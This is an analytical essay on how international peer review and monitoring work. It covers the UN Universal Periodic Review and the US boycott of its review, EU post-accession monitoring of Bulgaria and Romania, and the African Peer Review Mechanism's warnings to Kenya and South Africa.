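The study also measures what governments said they would do, and Terman and Voeten say clearly that it cannot determine the review's effect on human rights. They treated acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance, partly because of UPR Info's figures. They give 48% as the compliance rate for accepted recommendations, but that is the rate for all recommendations. If governments mostly accept what they already intend to do, then getting more recommendations accepted, as friendly states do, may not change much either.

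Terman and Byun's *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022) finds that politics affects the subject of the criticism as well as its tone. Governments tend to confront their adversaries over abuses that bear on a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with their friends. The two studies together suggest that the states most willing to raise the gravest abuses are often those the government under review is least inclined to listen to.

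If friendly states do have more influence, the mechanism is closest to peer pressure, working through particular relationships rather than the disapproval of states in general. It may also involve some conditionality, since a government that buys weapons has a reason to please its supplier even without a threat.

### Diplomats and experts

The UN also has committees of independent experts, known as treaty bodies, that monitor how states apply each of its main human rights treaties. They question many of the same governments about many of the same subjects as the Universal Periodic Review, so they are a useful comparison with a review by diplomats.

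In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019), Carraro used interviews and a survey to study how participants judged the Universal Periodic Review and the UN treaty bodies. They thought the review was better at putting pressure on governments, while the treaty bodies were better at helping officials learn and at giving an accurate picture of a country. Like Jongen's survey of the OECD's bribery group, this is evidence of what participants believe.

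The difference makes sense, though, because a foreign ministry deals with the states that criticise it in Geneva on many other matters, but may never meet the members of an expert committee again. The experts have more time and usually know the law better than a diplomat who has 80 seconds to speak. Terman and Voeten also observed that the diplomats rarely reveal previously unknown abuses. Officials who want to learn how to reform a prison system will get little help from a hundred short statements, many of them repetitive.

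The two procedures also depend on each other. The UN's compilation for each review draws on the treaty bodies' findings, so a diplomat can repeat in public what an expert committee has already established. Creamer and Simmons found evidence that reporting to the UN's torture committee affects how common torture is. That evidence is about review by experts and doesn't carry over to review by diplomats, who work faster and have their own governments' interests to consider.

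Milewicz and Goodin made a more hopeful case for the diplomats in *Deliberative Capacity Building through International Organizations* (2018). They argued that governments can learn to deliberate through the review, because each has to explain its conduct to its equals, hear their replies, and return to the same subjects a few years later. On this view, the main benefit could be a gradual change in how governments discuss human rights, both at home and in Geneva, which counting recommendations would not measure.

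The way governments use their speaking time gives some reason for doubt. In the early years, some delegations spent most or all of their time on an opening presentation, and they commonly answered questions in batches, which left most issues unaddressed. Members of parliament could continue the discussion at home, but Lane reports that only 32 states included any in their delegations in the third cycle.

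Milewicz and Goodin also suggested that if a government is carrying out its recommendations, reviewers should increasingly ask it to continue what it is doing rather than to take specific new steps. The share of "continue" recommendations rose from 14% in the first cycle to 20% in the third, but the share asking for specific action also rose, from 34% to 37%. The rise in "continue" recommendations could as easily reflect politeness as reform, because friendly governments also like to use them to take part without criticising anyone.

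Lane puts more weight on what happens inside the country, where courts, members of parliament and campaigners can cite a recommendation to support a claim they were already making. A few cases in UPR Info's study fit this account. Rwanda noted seven recommendations at its review in January 2011, then accepted two of them after consulting civil society groups. In 2014 Denmark accepted 20 of the 51 recommendations it had noted three years earlier. These are changes in what governments promised, but unlike most of the evidence, they came after the review had begun.

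### The United States stays away

A government risks little by taking part in the review, since it can decline any recommendation and faces no penalty for failing to carry out those it accepts. For almost 20 years, every state eventually attended. Israel missed its session in early 2013 but took part later that year. An article on the news site The Insider, *США стали первым государством, полностью отказавшимся от проверки в ООН*, mentions two milder cases: Haiti asked for a delay after its 2010 earthquake, and Nicaragua went through its review in 2024 but stayed away from the meeting to adopt the report.

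The United States broke this record. It failed to submit the national report due on 4 August 2025, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025), and sent nobody to its session on 7 November. The Trump administration's withdrawal from the Human Rights Council that year doesn't explain the absence, because the review covers all UN members, and the US took part in it after leaving the Council during Trump's first term.

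The Council responded the same day at a meeting of less than ten minutes. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Organizational meeting on a decision on non-cooperation of a State under review* (2025), it called on the US to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to encourage it to do so, and moved the review to late 2026. On 10 November 2026 the US stayed away again, the first time a state had missed a rescheduled session. The Council adopted a decision about "continued non-cooperation" without a vote and postponed the review to January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026).

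The Council holds that it can't review a country whose government is absent, so a state can block its own review by not attending. Rights groups wanted the Council to go ahead anyway. Foulkes (2026), in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running*, reported that UN insiders feared a review without the government would set a precedent, and that other governments would also stay away while campaigners presented their evidence. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) predicts instead that repeated postponement will lead governments to treat the review as optional. Human Rights Watch wants the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on the US in March 2027.

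There is too little experience to tell whether patience brings absent states back to the review. It worked with Israel, which returned within a year, but it has not worked with the US so far.

Human Rights Watch also argues that the review's ultimate strength is its universality. Reviewing every state does make it harder for a government to complain that it has been singled out, and in November 2025 Cuba's delegate praised the procedure for treating countries equally whatever their size or power. But universality doesn't answer complaints about the reviewers, because a review open to every state will always include some with poor records of their own. The State Department said that the US would not "be lectured" by Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan, according to TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review*.

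Full attendance was also weaker evidence of the review's authority than it looked. North Korea takes part, and few people would infer that its government respects the judgment of its peers. Many states may have attended because it demanded little of them and being the only absentee would have been embarrassing. If so, the US has made it less embarrassing for the next government to stay away, and the Council has not yet imposed any penalty to offset this.

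One Western diplomat told reporters in 2025 that the US's absence was "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", who would otherwise have had to comment on President Trump's record. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that allies would have criticised the US gently, but that it would have been more likely to listen to them than to other states.

The US also stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day of Trump's second inauguration, according to C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*. The US sells arms to many governments, so if Terman and Voeten are right, some of the governments it used to criticize had particular reason to listen to it.

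## EU monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania after accession

From 2007, the European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored the courts and anti-corruption efforts of Bulgaria and Romania. It called the procedure the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) and formally closed it in 2023. The two countries could not opt out, whereas governments reviewed at the UN can decline recommendations or, as the United States has shown, not take part at all.

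The CVM was not peer review. Its reviewers were officials of the European Commission, which has authority over member states, and they reviewed only Bulgaria and Romania, neither of which reviewed other member states in turn. The two cases still make a useful comparison, because the same reviewers used the same procedure on neighbouring countries that joined the EU on the same day with similar problems. By 2016 the Commission was praising Romania and complaining about Bulgaria, a difference that the procedure alone can't explain.

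### Why the EU kept monitoring two of its members

A country that wants to join the EU has a strong reason to do what the Commission asks. Bulgaria had to set closure dates for four nuclear reactors before the EU would open negotiations, according to Gateva's *Post-Accession Conditionality* (2010). That incentive disappears once the country joins. The Commission can still take a member to court for breaking EU law, but EU law contained few rules on how a state should organise its courts or pursue corrupt officials.

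Both countries did well where the rules were clear. In 2008 Bulgaria became the first member state with no backlog of EU directives to write into national law, but that year the Commission also published its most critical report on Bulgaria's courts and corruption.

The Commission had identified these problems in September 2006, when the EU could still have postponed accession by a year. The EU instead admitted both countries on 1 January 2007 and kept monitoring them. *Commission Decision 2006/929/EC* (2006) set six benchmarks for Bulgaria, and *Commission Decision 2006/928/EC* (2006) set four for Romania. Both countries had to improve their courts, investigate high-level corruption without party bias, and fight corruption in local government. Bulgaria also had to amend its constitution to make the judiciary clearly independent and accountable, and carry out a strategy against organised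 crime. Romania had to set up an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest.

Some of this was as vague as the UN recommendations that ask for "further steps". Bulgaria, for example, had to take "further measures" against corruption at its borders. The Commission made the benchmarks more specific through its reports, which it published twice a year until 2012 and mostly once a year after that. *The End of the CVM* (Marini, 2023) describes a technical paper, which Commission staff wrote after consulting public institutions, campaign groups and opposition politicians, and a shorter political report, which gave the Commission's verdict. The two governments took part in intensive consultations on the wording of the political report.

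Under the 2006 decisions, the Commission could also penalise a country that made too little progress by freeing the other member states from their duty to recognise its court rulings and arrest warrants. Gateva conducted more than 80 interviews in 2009, mostly with EU officials. One who had worked on the CVM told her that the Commission had never seriously planned to use this power, and another called it a "Mickey Mouse clause". Suspending cooperation between courts would have done nothing to improve them, and it would have discredited the EU's decision to admit the two countries. Some member states wanted the Commission to use the power, and in May 2009 the Dutch minister for EU affairs asked it to consider doing so. The power expired unused at the end of that year.

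### How the two records diverged

Most researchers thought that monitoring without sanctions had failed. Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2016) checked this in *Compliance with the European Union's Anti-Corruption Conditions*, a study for the EU-funded MAXCAP project. They coded the Commission's assessments of each of its demands on corruption between 2007 and 2015, and found 39 separate demands on Romania and 41 on Bulgaria. The Commission assessed most of these several times, which gave 600 observations, 369 of them for Romania.

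By this measure, Romania's compliance improved over time and was high by 2015, while Bulgaria's improved only modestly. But the measure is based on the Commission's own judgments, and the Commission had reasons to find progress, which would justify its work. It also made almost entirely different demands of the two countries, so Romania's may have been easier to meet. People Sedelmeier and Lacatus interviewed in Romania thought progress in local government had been slower than the scores indicated.

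The contrast is nonetheless too large to dismiss as an artefact of the scoring. In its January 2016 reports, the Commission called Romania's record on high-level corruption "impressive" and found that Bulgaria still had no solid record (Gateva 2016, *On different tracks*). The gap was fairly new, however, and the Commission later stopped reporting on Bulgaria first, although Romania had the stronger record in 2016.

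| Period | Romania | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | The prime minister dismisses the reforming justice minister, and parliament shields politicians from trial | The Commission suspends EU funds, and the governing Socialists lose the 2009 election |
| 2010 | The Constitutional Court disables the integrity agency, and parliament restores a weaker one | The Commission praises the new government's momentum |
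| 2011–2016 | Prosecutors win more cases against senior politicians, despite a constitutional crisis in 2012 | The leaders of the judiciary resist reform, and high-level cases seldom end in conviction |
| 2017–2019 | The government weakens earlier reforms, and the Commission adds eight recommendations | The Commission declares every benchmark met in 2019 |
| 2021–2022 | The Commission reports a recovery, then declares every benchmark met | The Commission no longer reports under the CVM |

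### Romania's prosecutors and their opponents

Romania, unlike Bulgaria, had a specialised prosecution office for corruption, the National Anticorruption Directorate (DNA). Its prosecutors had the legal status of magistrates and did not answer to any political body. They were also well paid, which made them less likely to leave or take bribes.

The office achieved little at first. Only 25 of the 109 cases it prosecuted in 2007 led to prison sentences, mostly of the minimum three years, according to Vachudova and Spendzharova's *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2012). Final court decisions in its cases rose from 85 in 2010 to 158 in 2011. Sedelmeier and Lacatus report that its work picked up further after Laura Codruța Kövesi became chief prosecutor in 2013, as older staff retired and younger prosecutors gained confidence from winning cases.

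The Commission's reports worked through domestic empowerment rather than by building any of these cases. The prosecutors were among the main beneficiaries, because members of parliament from all the main parties wanted to limit them and a critical report made it harder to do so openly. Campaign groups supplied information for the reports, then quoted them against politicians and in funding applications. Officials used the reports as templates for new institutions.

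The best evidence comes from Romania's other new institution, the National Integrity Agency, which checked officials' wealth. In April 2010 the Constitutional Court declared many of its activities unconstitutional. The press revealed that the agency was investigating seven of the court's nine judges. In July the Commission reported that Romania had broken the commitments it made on joining the EU, and in August parliament voted to restore the agency.

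The order of events gives unusually good reason to think the report had an effect. Parliament had been attacking the agency, so it was not already planning to rescue it, yet it acted within weeks of the report. The new law still limited the scope of the agency's investigations and abolished its asset control commissions, which suggests that parliament gave the Commission as little as it thought it could.

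In 2012 a new Romanian government led by the Social Democrats tried to remove President Traian Băsescu, undermining the independence of the Constitutional Court in the process. The EU objected strongly. Băsescu stayed in office because too few people voted in the referendum on his removal. Sedelmeier and Lacatus note that scholars disagree about how to judge this episode. Some counted it as a failure because years of monitoring had not prevented the crisis, while Sedelmeier had earlier counted it as a success because EU pressure stopped the government.

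The next attempt came when the CVM seemed nearly over. In January 2017 the Commission said it could stop monitoring Romania once the country had carried out twelve recommendations, many of them meant to make the reforms irreversible. Later that month, a new Social Democratic government issued an emergency decree that would have decriminalised some abuse of office. It withdrew the decree after enormous street protests. In 2018 it secured Kövesi's dismissal after the Constitutional Court overrode the president's refusal to remove her.

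According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023), the government's steps reopened issues that the Commission had considered closed. The Commission responded with eight further recommendations in November 2018. It saw renewed progress only in 2021, under a different government. Its criticism probably helped opponents of the earlier steps, but for almost three years it did not stop a determined majority in parliament.

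### Resistance inside Bulgaria's judiciary

Bulgaria amended its constitution in 2007, as its first benchmark required. The amendments gave the judiciary a formal basis for independence and accountability but did not change who ran it.

The Socialist-led coalition government of the time passed anti-corruption laws and action plans that had few practical results. Bulgaria also had fewer people free to use the Commission's reports against the government. Vachudova and Spendzharova cite research finding that about three-quarters of members of parliament and ministers, and 90% of mayors, sat on the boards of non-governmental organisations. Many of these organisations depended on EU grants that the government distributed, so they had reason not to criticise it. A few established research groups did expose corruption.

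A new party, GERB, won the 2009 election on a promise to fight corruption. Its government banned senior officials from the boards of such organisations and made public contracts more transparent. A court sentenced a businessman, Mario Nikolov, to 12 years in prison for defrauding the EU of €7.5 million. In July 2010 the Commission reported that Bulgaria was tackling organised crime actively for the first time since monitoring began.

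Reform made much less progress in the courts. The Supreme Judicial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors, made appointments in 2011 that caused a public outcry. The Commission complained that the judiciary's leaders had yet to show real commitment to reform. Prosecutors often lacked good evidence because investigators had too few resources and powers, and judges had little time for each case.

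A government couldn't simply overrule a judicial council that resisted reform, because the Commission also asked it to protect the independence of the courts. If ministers had replaced the council's members, they might just have appointed their own allies. The same difficulty arose over a bill to let the state seize suspected criminal assets before a verdict. Parliament rejected it in July 2011, after some members warned that a government could use it against its opponents, as the communists had done. These arguments were reasonable, but they also served the interests of anyone with unexplained wealth.

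Conservative judges resisted reform in both countries, so their resistance alone can't explain the difference between Bulgaria and Romania. But Romania had a group of independent prosecutors who could make progress on corruption without waiting for the rest of the judiciary to change.

### Competing parties or strong institutions

Vachudova and Spendzharova thought party competition determined whether the EU's reports had any effect. On their account, a critical report hurts a government when voters care about corruption and a credible rival can promise to do better. They followed politics in Bulgaria and Romania until early 2012 and used World Bank indicators to compare the two countries with other post-communist states. Bulgaria had such a rival in GERB, whereas Romania's established parties formed a "political cartel" that benefited from corruption. They predicted that corruption in Romania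 would deepen if the Social Democrats took power.

Romania's compliance scores kept rising after the Social Democrats took power in 2012, so Sedelmeier and Lacatus doubted that parties were the main explanation. They also found that Romania and Bulgaria were similar in public support for the EU, media freedom and the economic position of their governments. In a 2015 survey, 73% of Romanians and 78% of Bulgarians wanted the CVM to continue. Sedelmeier and Lacatus concluded from their interviews in Romania that the country, unlike Bulgaria, had created strong institutions whose staff used their powers.

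This explanation is persuasive for the years up to 2015, but it is partly circular. Ten of the 39 demands on Romania concerned the integrity agency, so Romania scored well partly because it had the institution that is supposed to explain its score. The argument is stronger for the prosecutors, because it rests on their results in court and not only on the existence of their office. Even so, Sedelmeier and Lacatus interviewed people only in Romania, and many of them worked in the institutions or campaign groups that the CVM supported.

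Party politics also looks more important when the years after 2015 are included. The Social Democrats tolerated the prosecutors for several years, then began to weaken them in 2017. Strong institutions advanced reform while governments left them alone, but they could not guarantee that this would last.

The origin of these institutions also needs explaining. Monica Macovei, the justice minister whom the prime minister dismissed in 2007, had strengthened the prosecutors with the government's support while the EU could still delay Romania's entry. Pre-accession conditionality probably helped Romania build the institution that the later reports helped to protect. Bulgaria joined the EU without an equivalent institution.

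### Compliance and actual corruption

Higher compliance did not clearly mean less corruption. Sedelmeier and Lacatus compared their compliance scores with the World Bank's index of how well countries control corruption. The correlation was only 0.295, where 1 is a perfect match, and it rose to 0.373 when they allowed a year for reforms to take effect.

After accession, the index for Bulgaria and Romania each stood on average at 97% of its 2007 level, while the eight post-communist countries that had joined in 2004 stood at 99% of theirs. Those eight were not monitored under the CVM, so on these figures the monitored countries did slightly worse. But the EU had chosen to monitor Bulgaria and Romania because their problems were more serious, and their scores might have fallen further without the CVM.

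The index relies largely on perceptions, which anti-corruption prosecutions can worsen. When prosecutors put a former minister on trial, newspapers report a crime that had been secret, and the public may conclude that corruption is getting worse.

### Suspended funds and Schengen entry

The CVM's own penalty was weak, but governments could also lose EU funds while under monitoring. In July 2008 the Commission suspended more than €500 million of EU funds for Bulgaria because of suspected fraud and weak controls. Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of this in November, when a deadline passed. The Commission also suspended €142 million in farm payments to Romania.

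The Commission took these steps under its power to suspend funds to any member state that mismanages them, not as a legal penalty for missing the benchmarks. Its report on Bulgaria's handling of the money was separate from the CVM report, but the two came out together, so Bulgarians could easily take the suspension as punishment for failing to reform.

Suspending funds had a more visible effect than criticism. One EU official told Gateva that when the EU takes money away, "they feel the heat". The suspension didn't lead the Socialists to reform convincingly, but Vachudova and Spendzharova believe it contributed to their defeat in 2009. If they are right, conditionality worked partly by changing who was in power. The Commission released funds after its favourable report of July 2010, which gave the new government a success to show voters.

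The other lever was entry to the Schengen area, where people can cross borders without passport checks. In 2009 the Commission considered making entry depend on the CVM but dropped the idea. France and Germany made the connection in a joint letter in December 2010, which called for irreversible progress on corruption before Bulgaria or Romania joined. The Netherlands later demanded two positive CVM reports. Since all existing members had to agree, any one of them could impose such a condition.

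Researchers disagree about whether linking Schengen entry to the monitoring worked. Vachudova and Spendzharova argued in 2012 that it had triggered reform in both countries, because voters wanted to travel freely. The people whom Sedelmeier and Lacatus later interviewed in Romania thought that any extra pressure had been ineffective, and that the link had given the government an excuse, since politicians could dismiss the Commission's criticism by complaining that the EU had changed the rules for Schengen.

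The later account fits the evidence better. Both countries wanted to enter Schengen and faced the same obstacle, but only Romania's compliance improved much after 2010. Bulgaria's parliament rejected the asset seizure bill seven months after the French and German letter. Romania's improvement didn't bring it into Schengen, which must have weakened the incentive. The two countries joined fully only in January 2025, more than a year after the CVM ended.

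The revival of Romania's integrity agency is a better test of what the reports could achieve on their own. By the summer of 2010 the CVM's own sanctions had expired, and France and Germany had not yet written their letter. The test is imperfect, because an official had told Gateva in 2009 that a negative assessment would make Schengen entry extremely difficult, and Romanian politicians may have expected the same. But no government had yet made a formal threat, and parliament still reversed itself within weeks.

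### How the EU's court hardened the benchmarks

For 14 years most people treated the CVM as a form of political pressure. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on six joined cases from Romania. According to Marini, the court held that the 2006 decisions and their benchmarks were legally binding and had direct effect, so people can rely on them in national courts. The Commission's recommendations were not binding in themselves, but Romania had to take them into account.

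This allowed campaign groups and individuals to ask a judge to examine whether a law breached the benchmarks, instead of having to persuade parliament that it contradicted the Commission's advice. The judge could then refer the question to the EU's court. In one of the six cases, the Judicial Inspectorate, which investigates complaints against judges, had refused to release statistics on its disciplinary proceedings. Judges also challenged a special section that the Social Democratic government had set up to investigate judges and prosecutors. Parliament abolished the section in 2022.

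The new legal force depended on national judges being willing to use it. Soon after the 2021 judgment, Romania's Constitutional Court held that ordinary judges could not set aside laws it had found constitutional. The EU's court rejected this position, but a Romanian judge who followed the EU's court could still expect trouble in Romania. The Commission made little use of the judgment. Advocate General Collins, an adviser to the EU's court, observed that the Commission had brought no legal action over the recommendations in its 2021 report, although Romania seemed not to have followed them.

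The ruling also came too late to help Bulgaria much. The Commission had stopped reporting on Bulgaria in 2019, although the court later confirmed that the decisions remained in force until the Commission repealed them. It did so in 2023, removing the legal basis that had made the benchmarks useful to litigants.

### Closure in 2023 and what followed

The Commission's final verdicts are weak evidence that the two countries had solved their problems. In April 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, then a candidate for president of the Commission, promised at a party gathering in Sofia to end the CVM for Bulgaria by the end of his term. In October 2019, as his term was ending, the Commission declared that Bulgaria had met every benchmark. Romania, which the Commission had recently considered well ahead of Bulgaria, did not receive the same verdict until November 2022.

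The European Parliament disagreed about Bulgaria, pointing in October 2020 to the lack of convictions for high-level corruption and saying that the rule of law had deteriorated. Marini reports that several member states also had doubts, but the Commission only had to consult the other institutions. The Commission formally closed both procedures on 15 September 2023 (Wahl, 2023, *Commission Formally Closes Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania*).

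Both countries now come under the annual Rule of Law Report, which covers every member state. This addresses the old complaint that the EU had singled them out. But the report's recommendations lack the legal force that the court gave the benchmarks, so they are less useful to Bulgarians and Romanians who want to challenge a law.

The reforms have had mixed results since then. Six weeks after the closure, the FATF put Bulgaria on its grey list. In December 2023 Bulgaria's parliament adopted the kind of constitutional reform the Commission had long wanted, limiting the chief prosecutor's powers and dividing the Supreme Judicial Council in two. The European Commission (2024) welcomed it as a comprehensive attempt to address long-standing concerns. Days later, in July 2024, the Constitutional Court struck down central parts of the reform, including the division of the council.

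Romania kept its specialised prosecutors, but they found it harder to secure lasting convictions. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 and 2022 against the rules on time limits for criminal cases, and many corruption defendants then escaped punishment because their cases were too old. The second ruling came months before the Commission declared that Romania had met its benchmarks.

Broader measures don't show improvement over the whole period either. Medina Bernabé (2024) points out in *Mecanismo de cooperación y verificación para Rumanía y Bulgaria* that both countries scored lower on the Democracy Index in 2022 than in 2006. Romania fell from 7.06 to 6.45 out of 10, and Bulgaria from 7.10 to about 6.5. The index covers elections, political participation, civil liberties and the working of government, so it doesn't measure the courts or corruption separately. But the scores suggest that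 Romania's much better record under the CVM didn't make it a noticeably stronger democracy than Bulgaria.

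## The African Peer Review Mechanism

In the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM), presidents and prime ministers review one another's countries. Most of these leaders have a great deal of power over budgets and legislation, which the delegates who feel the pressure in the OECD's bribery reviews often lack. If peer pressure works best on people who can act on it, it should work well in the APRM.

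The mechanism's experts also described tensions in Kenya and South Africa that later led to mass violence. These cases show that outsiders can diagnose a country's problems well, but that their diagnosis may lead to little action.

### How a review works

The APRM grew out of the New Partnership for Africa's Development, a 2001 programme in which African leaders promised better government and hoped for more aid and investment. The first countries joined in March 2003. Joining is voluntary for members of the African Union (AU), the continent's main intergovernmental organisation.

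Gruzd (2014), in *The African Peer Review Mechanism*, a study for the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), describes the stages of a review, which begins with the country assessing itself. The government typically sets up a national council that includes people from outside government, and research institutes work through a 105-page questionnaire on democracy, economic management, corporate governance and social development. The institutes interview experts, survey households and hold public meetings. The country then submits its self-assessment and a draft programme of action listing the reforms it intends to make.

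Next, a member of the Panel of Eminent Persons, the small group that manages the reviews, leads a team of African experts on a visit to the country. The government can attach comments to the panel's report but can't change it. The heads of state discuss the report at their Forum, usually alongside an AU summit, and the mechanism is supposed to publish it six months later. The government should then report on its progress every year.

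Each country's review costs an estimated $1 million to $3 million, and the self-assessment has taken longer than the planned six to nine months. The founders expected a new review every two to four years, but after a decade no country had completed a second one. They mentioned sanctions as a last resort but did not specify any.

### Kenya's ethnic divisions

Graça Machel, a member of the panel, led a team of 18 to Kenya in October 2005, during a bitter campaign over a new constitution. Voters rejected the draft in November by 57% to 43%, and President Mwai Kibaki dismissed almost his entire cabinet. The panel sent three people back in April 2006 to assess the consequences.

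The African Peer Review Mechanism's *Country Review Report of the Republic of Kenya* (2006) called the country "a bastion of stability" compared with its neighbours, but also found many of the conditions that had accompanied civil strife elsewhere, including "strong ethnic divisions", political manipulation and endemic corruption. It cited the organised attacks of the 1992 and 1997 election years. In 1992, about 2,000 people died and 500,000 lost their homes. An official commission found that prominent politicians and officials had helped to fuel the violence, yet many of those it named had never been investigated, and some were still ministers or members of parliament.

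The panel urged Kenya to redistribute land and share power in central government. It also asked the AU to appoint a group of eminent persons to help settle the constitutional dispute. Kibaki had already appointed his own committee under Bethuel Kiplagat, who also chaired the APRM panel. To the panel's credit, its report recorded the opposition's objections to that committee.

The report's assessment of the electoral commission was less perceptive. It praised the commission's independence in the referendum, but in December 2007 the commission declared Kibaki re-elected, the opposition rejected the result, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed.

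The Kenyan government had not hidden the report. It attached about 70 pages of comments, and newspapers serialised the text. The government's later progress reports listed 148 peace committees and a law on political parties, which the panel had called for. But Gruzd judged that the government had not heeded the warning about violence, and that its main development plan seemed to leave out the review's recommendations.

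Early in 2008 Kofi Annan led an AU-backed team of mediators, including Machel, that was much like the group the panel had asked for in 2006. The reconciliation accord referred to the review, whose recommendations also helped inform Kenya's new constitution. As with the UK's bribery law, reviewers had proposals ready when a crisis forced politicians to act, but the review should have helped prevent the crisis in Kenya.

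### Xenophobia in South Africa

The experts visited South Africa in July 2006, and their report leaked the following January. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, the report warned that people increasingly blamed foreigners for crime, and that this was causing xenophobia and more attacks. People accused Nigerians, Zimbabweans and Mozambicans in particular of drug dealing and robbery. Somali traders had recently been attacked in Cape Town. A summary in the US Embassy Pretoria's *Cable 07PRETORIA607* (2007) listed xenophobia against other Africans among the country's critical challenges and described it as "on the rise".

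The heads of state did not discuss the report that month. The South African Government's *G Fraser-Moleketi on African Peer Review Mechanism Country Review Report* (2007) explained that the report was still a draft, contained factual errors and left out the country's latest programme of action. When President Thabo Mbeki presented his response in July, the South African Government's *Presidency on African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) Country Review Report* (2007) called the report positive and stressed the 18 best practices it had identified. Mbeki called the finding that xenophobic tendencies prevailed "simply not true", the Mail & Guardian reported.

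The final report became public on 6 December 2007. That week IOL's *Mbeki rubbishes African Peer Review criticism* (2007) reported that the government had still not tackled most of the panel's criticisms. In May 2008 attacks on foreigners killed at least 67 people and drove tens of thousands from their homes.

Even the xenophobic attacks led to less change than one might expect. In 2011 a civil society project that monitored South Africa's follow-up gave the government its lowest rating on xenophobia and found "an element of denialism" among some officials, according to Lawyers for Human Rights' *South African Government gets lowest rating on xenophobia by APRM*. Campaigners had been asking for a national summit on xenophobia since the 2007 warning, but Fabricius's *SA agrees to xenophobia summit* reports that the government agreed only years later. The African Peer Review Mechanism's *APRM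 South Africa Country Report II* (2024) again lists xenophobic incidents among the country's problems.

Mbeki later criticised Kenya for ignoring the warning it had received. When asked whether he regretted South Africa's failure to act on its own warning, he attacked the premise, according to Adebajo's hostile opinion piece, *Prof Adebajo on 'Thabo Mbeki's Xenophobia Denialism'*.

### Accuracy and influence

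Both reports identified real dangers, though neither predicted when violence would break out. People remember these two warnings because violence followed. Gruzd lists managing diversity as a problem common to the mechanism's reports, so a fair test of their accuracy would include countries that received similar warnings and stayed peaceful.

The two governments probably learned little from the reports, so ignorance is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Kenya's own commission had already investigated the earlier attacks. In South Africa, according to the US Department of Justice, a university paper for public hearings had described the country as "a highly xenophobic society" in January 2005.

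It is also uncertain whether following the panel's advice would have prevented the violence. Kenya had 18 months between the leaders' discussion of its report and the election, which was too short to resolve land disputes dating back to colonial rule but long enough to bring in mediators.

### Are members better governed?

The best-known statistic in the mechanism's favour comes from *Africa's Governance Trajectory*, a SAIIA briefing (Rubidge, 2023). Rubidge used the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, which classifies countries by how their overall scores changed between 2012 and 2021. A third of APRM members were in the top category, "increasing improvement", compared with 8.3% of non-members. She concluded that members were more likely to practise good governance.

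But the index category measures the direction and pace of change, not how well a country is governed. Mauritius, the only African country that the Economist Intelligence Unit rated a full democracy in 2022, was in the worst category because its score was falling at an increasing rate. Equatorial Guinea, a long-standing dictatorship, was in the best category.

Dividing the members by whether they had been reviewed also changes the comparison. The table counts the countries in Rubidge's annex.

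| Group | Countries | In the top category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Members never reviewed | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Members with at least one review, full or targeted | 27 | 6 | 22% |

The members that had never undergone a review did best, so it is hard to credit the reviews with an advantage that comes mostly from these countries. Two of the eight, Botswana and Seychelles, joined only in 2019 and 2020, after most of the period had passed. The results don't show that reviews are harmful, because the groups are small and governments choose whether to go ahead with a review.

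(The annex also appears to misclassify the Republic of Congo, which both Gruzd and the 2006 Kenyan report list as a member. Moving it changes the result very little.)

Selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose Africa had 50 states, 30 at peace and 20 in conflict, and reviews had no effect at all. Twelve of the peaceful states (40%) and two of the states in conflict (10%) improve quickly. All the peaceful states join, because their governments can organise a national consultation and don't mind the scrutiny. Half of the states in conflict join, including one of the two that improve.

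Then 13 of the mechanism's 40 members (32.5%) would have improved quickly, compared with one of the ten non-members (10%). These figures are close to Rubidge's, even though membership had no effect in this example. The real non-members in her data include Libya, Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, where war is a more likely explanation for poor government than the lack of peer review. Rubidge cautions that well-governed states may be more likely to join.

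### Laws, plans and public consultation

Individual reforms provide better evidence of influence than the averages do. In Uganda, women's rights campaigners persuaded the president to sign the Domestic Violence Act shortly before an APRM meeting. Other Ugandan groups used the review to get the government to ratify the Maputo Protocol, an AU treaty on women's rights, just before the country hosted an AU summit in July 2010. Both are cases of domestic empowerment, because local campaigners chose the demands and pressed for them. The timing also fits peer pressure, since a president about to meet his colleagues would prefer to bring good news.

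Ghana reported the largest set of reforms, including laws on human trafficking, disability, whistle-blowers and domestic violence, and new anti-corruption agencies. Its leaders had promised in advance to carry out the panel's recommendations, so they were probably inclined to reform anyway. Ghana also shrank its cabinet on the panel's advice, then let it grow again.

A study that Gruzd cites found that between 30% and 70% of the programmes of action in four countries consisted of projects that already existed, so the APRM can get too much credit for reforms. It can also get too little, as it did after its report on South Africa criticised floor-crossing, the practice of changing parties while keeping one's seat in parliament. Mbeki disputed that finding too, but South Africa eventually abolished the practice, and the APRM got no credit.

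The consultation may have mattered as much as the recommendations. Ahmed Mohiddin, who took part in several missions, told Gruzd that ordinary citizens very rarely get to question a minister and receive an answer. In South Africa, civil society groups formed a coalition to demand a part in the process. The US embassy thought the review there had produced "a healthy debate", despite the government's sometimes heavy-handed role. These benefits depended on how much freedom people already had. In Rwanda, officials dominated the national commission, which left out critical organisations. Public involvement also tended to decline after the self-assessment, when governments took charge of carrying out the reforms.

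### Decline and revival

By the end of 2015, 33 countries had joined the APRM but only 17 had completed a review, the last of them in 2013. The secretariat had been without a permanent chief executive for more than seven years, according to Semela's *Assessing the Implications of the APRM's Expanded Mandate* (2021).

Heads of state often skipped the Forum and sent deputies or ministers, who counted as observers and sometimes could not speak. New reviews took up most of the Forum's time, leaving little for progress reports. The panel issued no public criticism when those reports were late or missing. SAIIA's *Kenya*, a page that tracks the country's reviews, lists only one published progress report.

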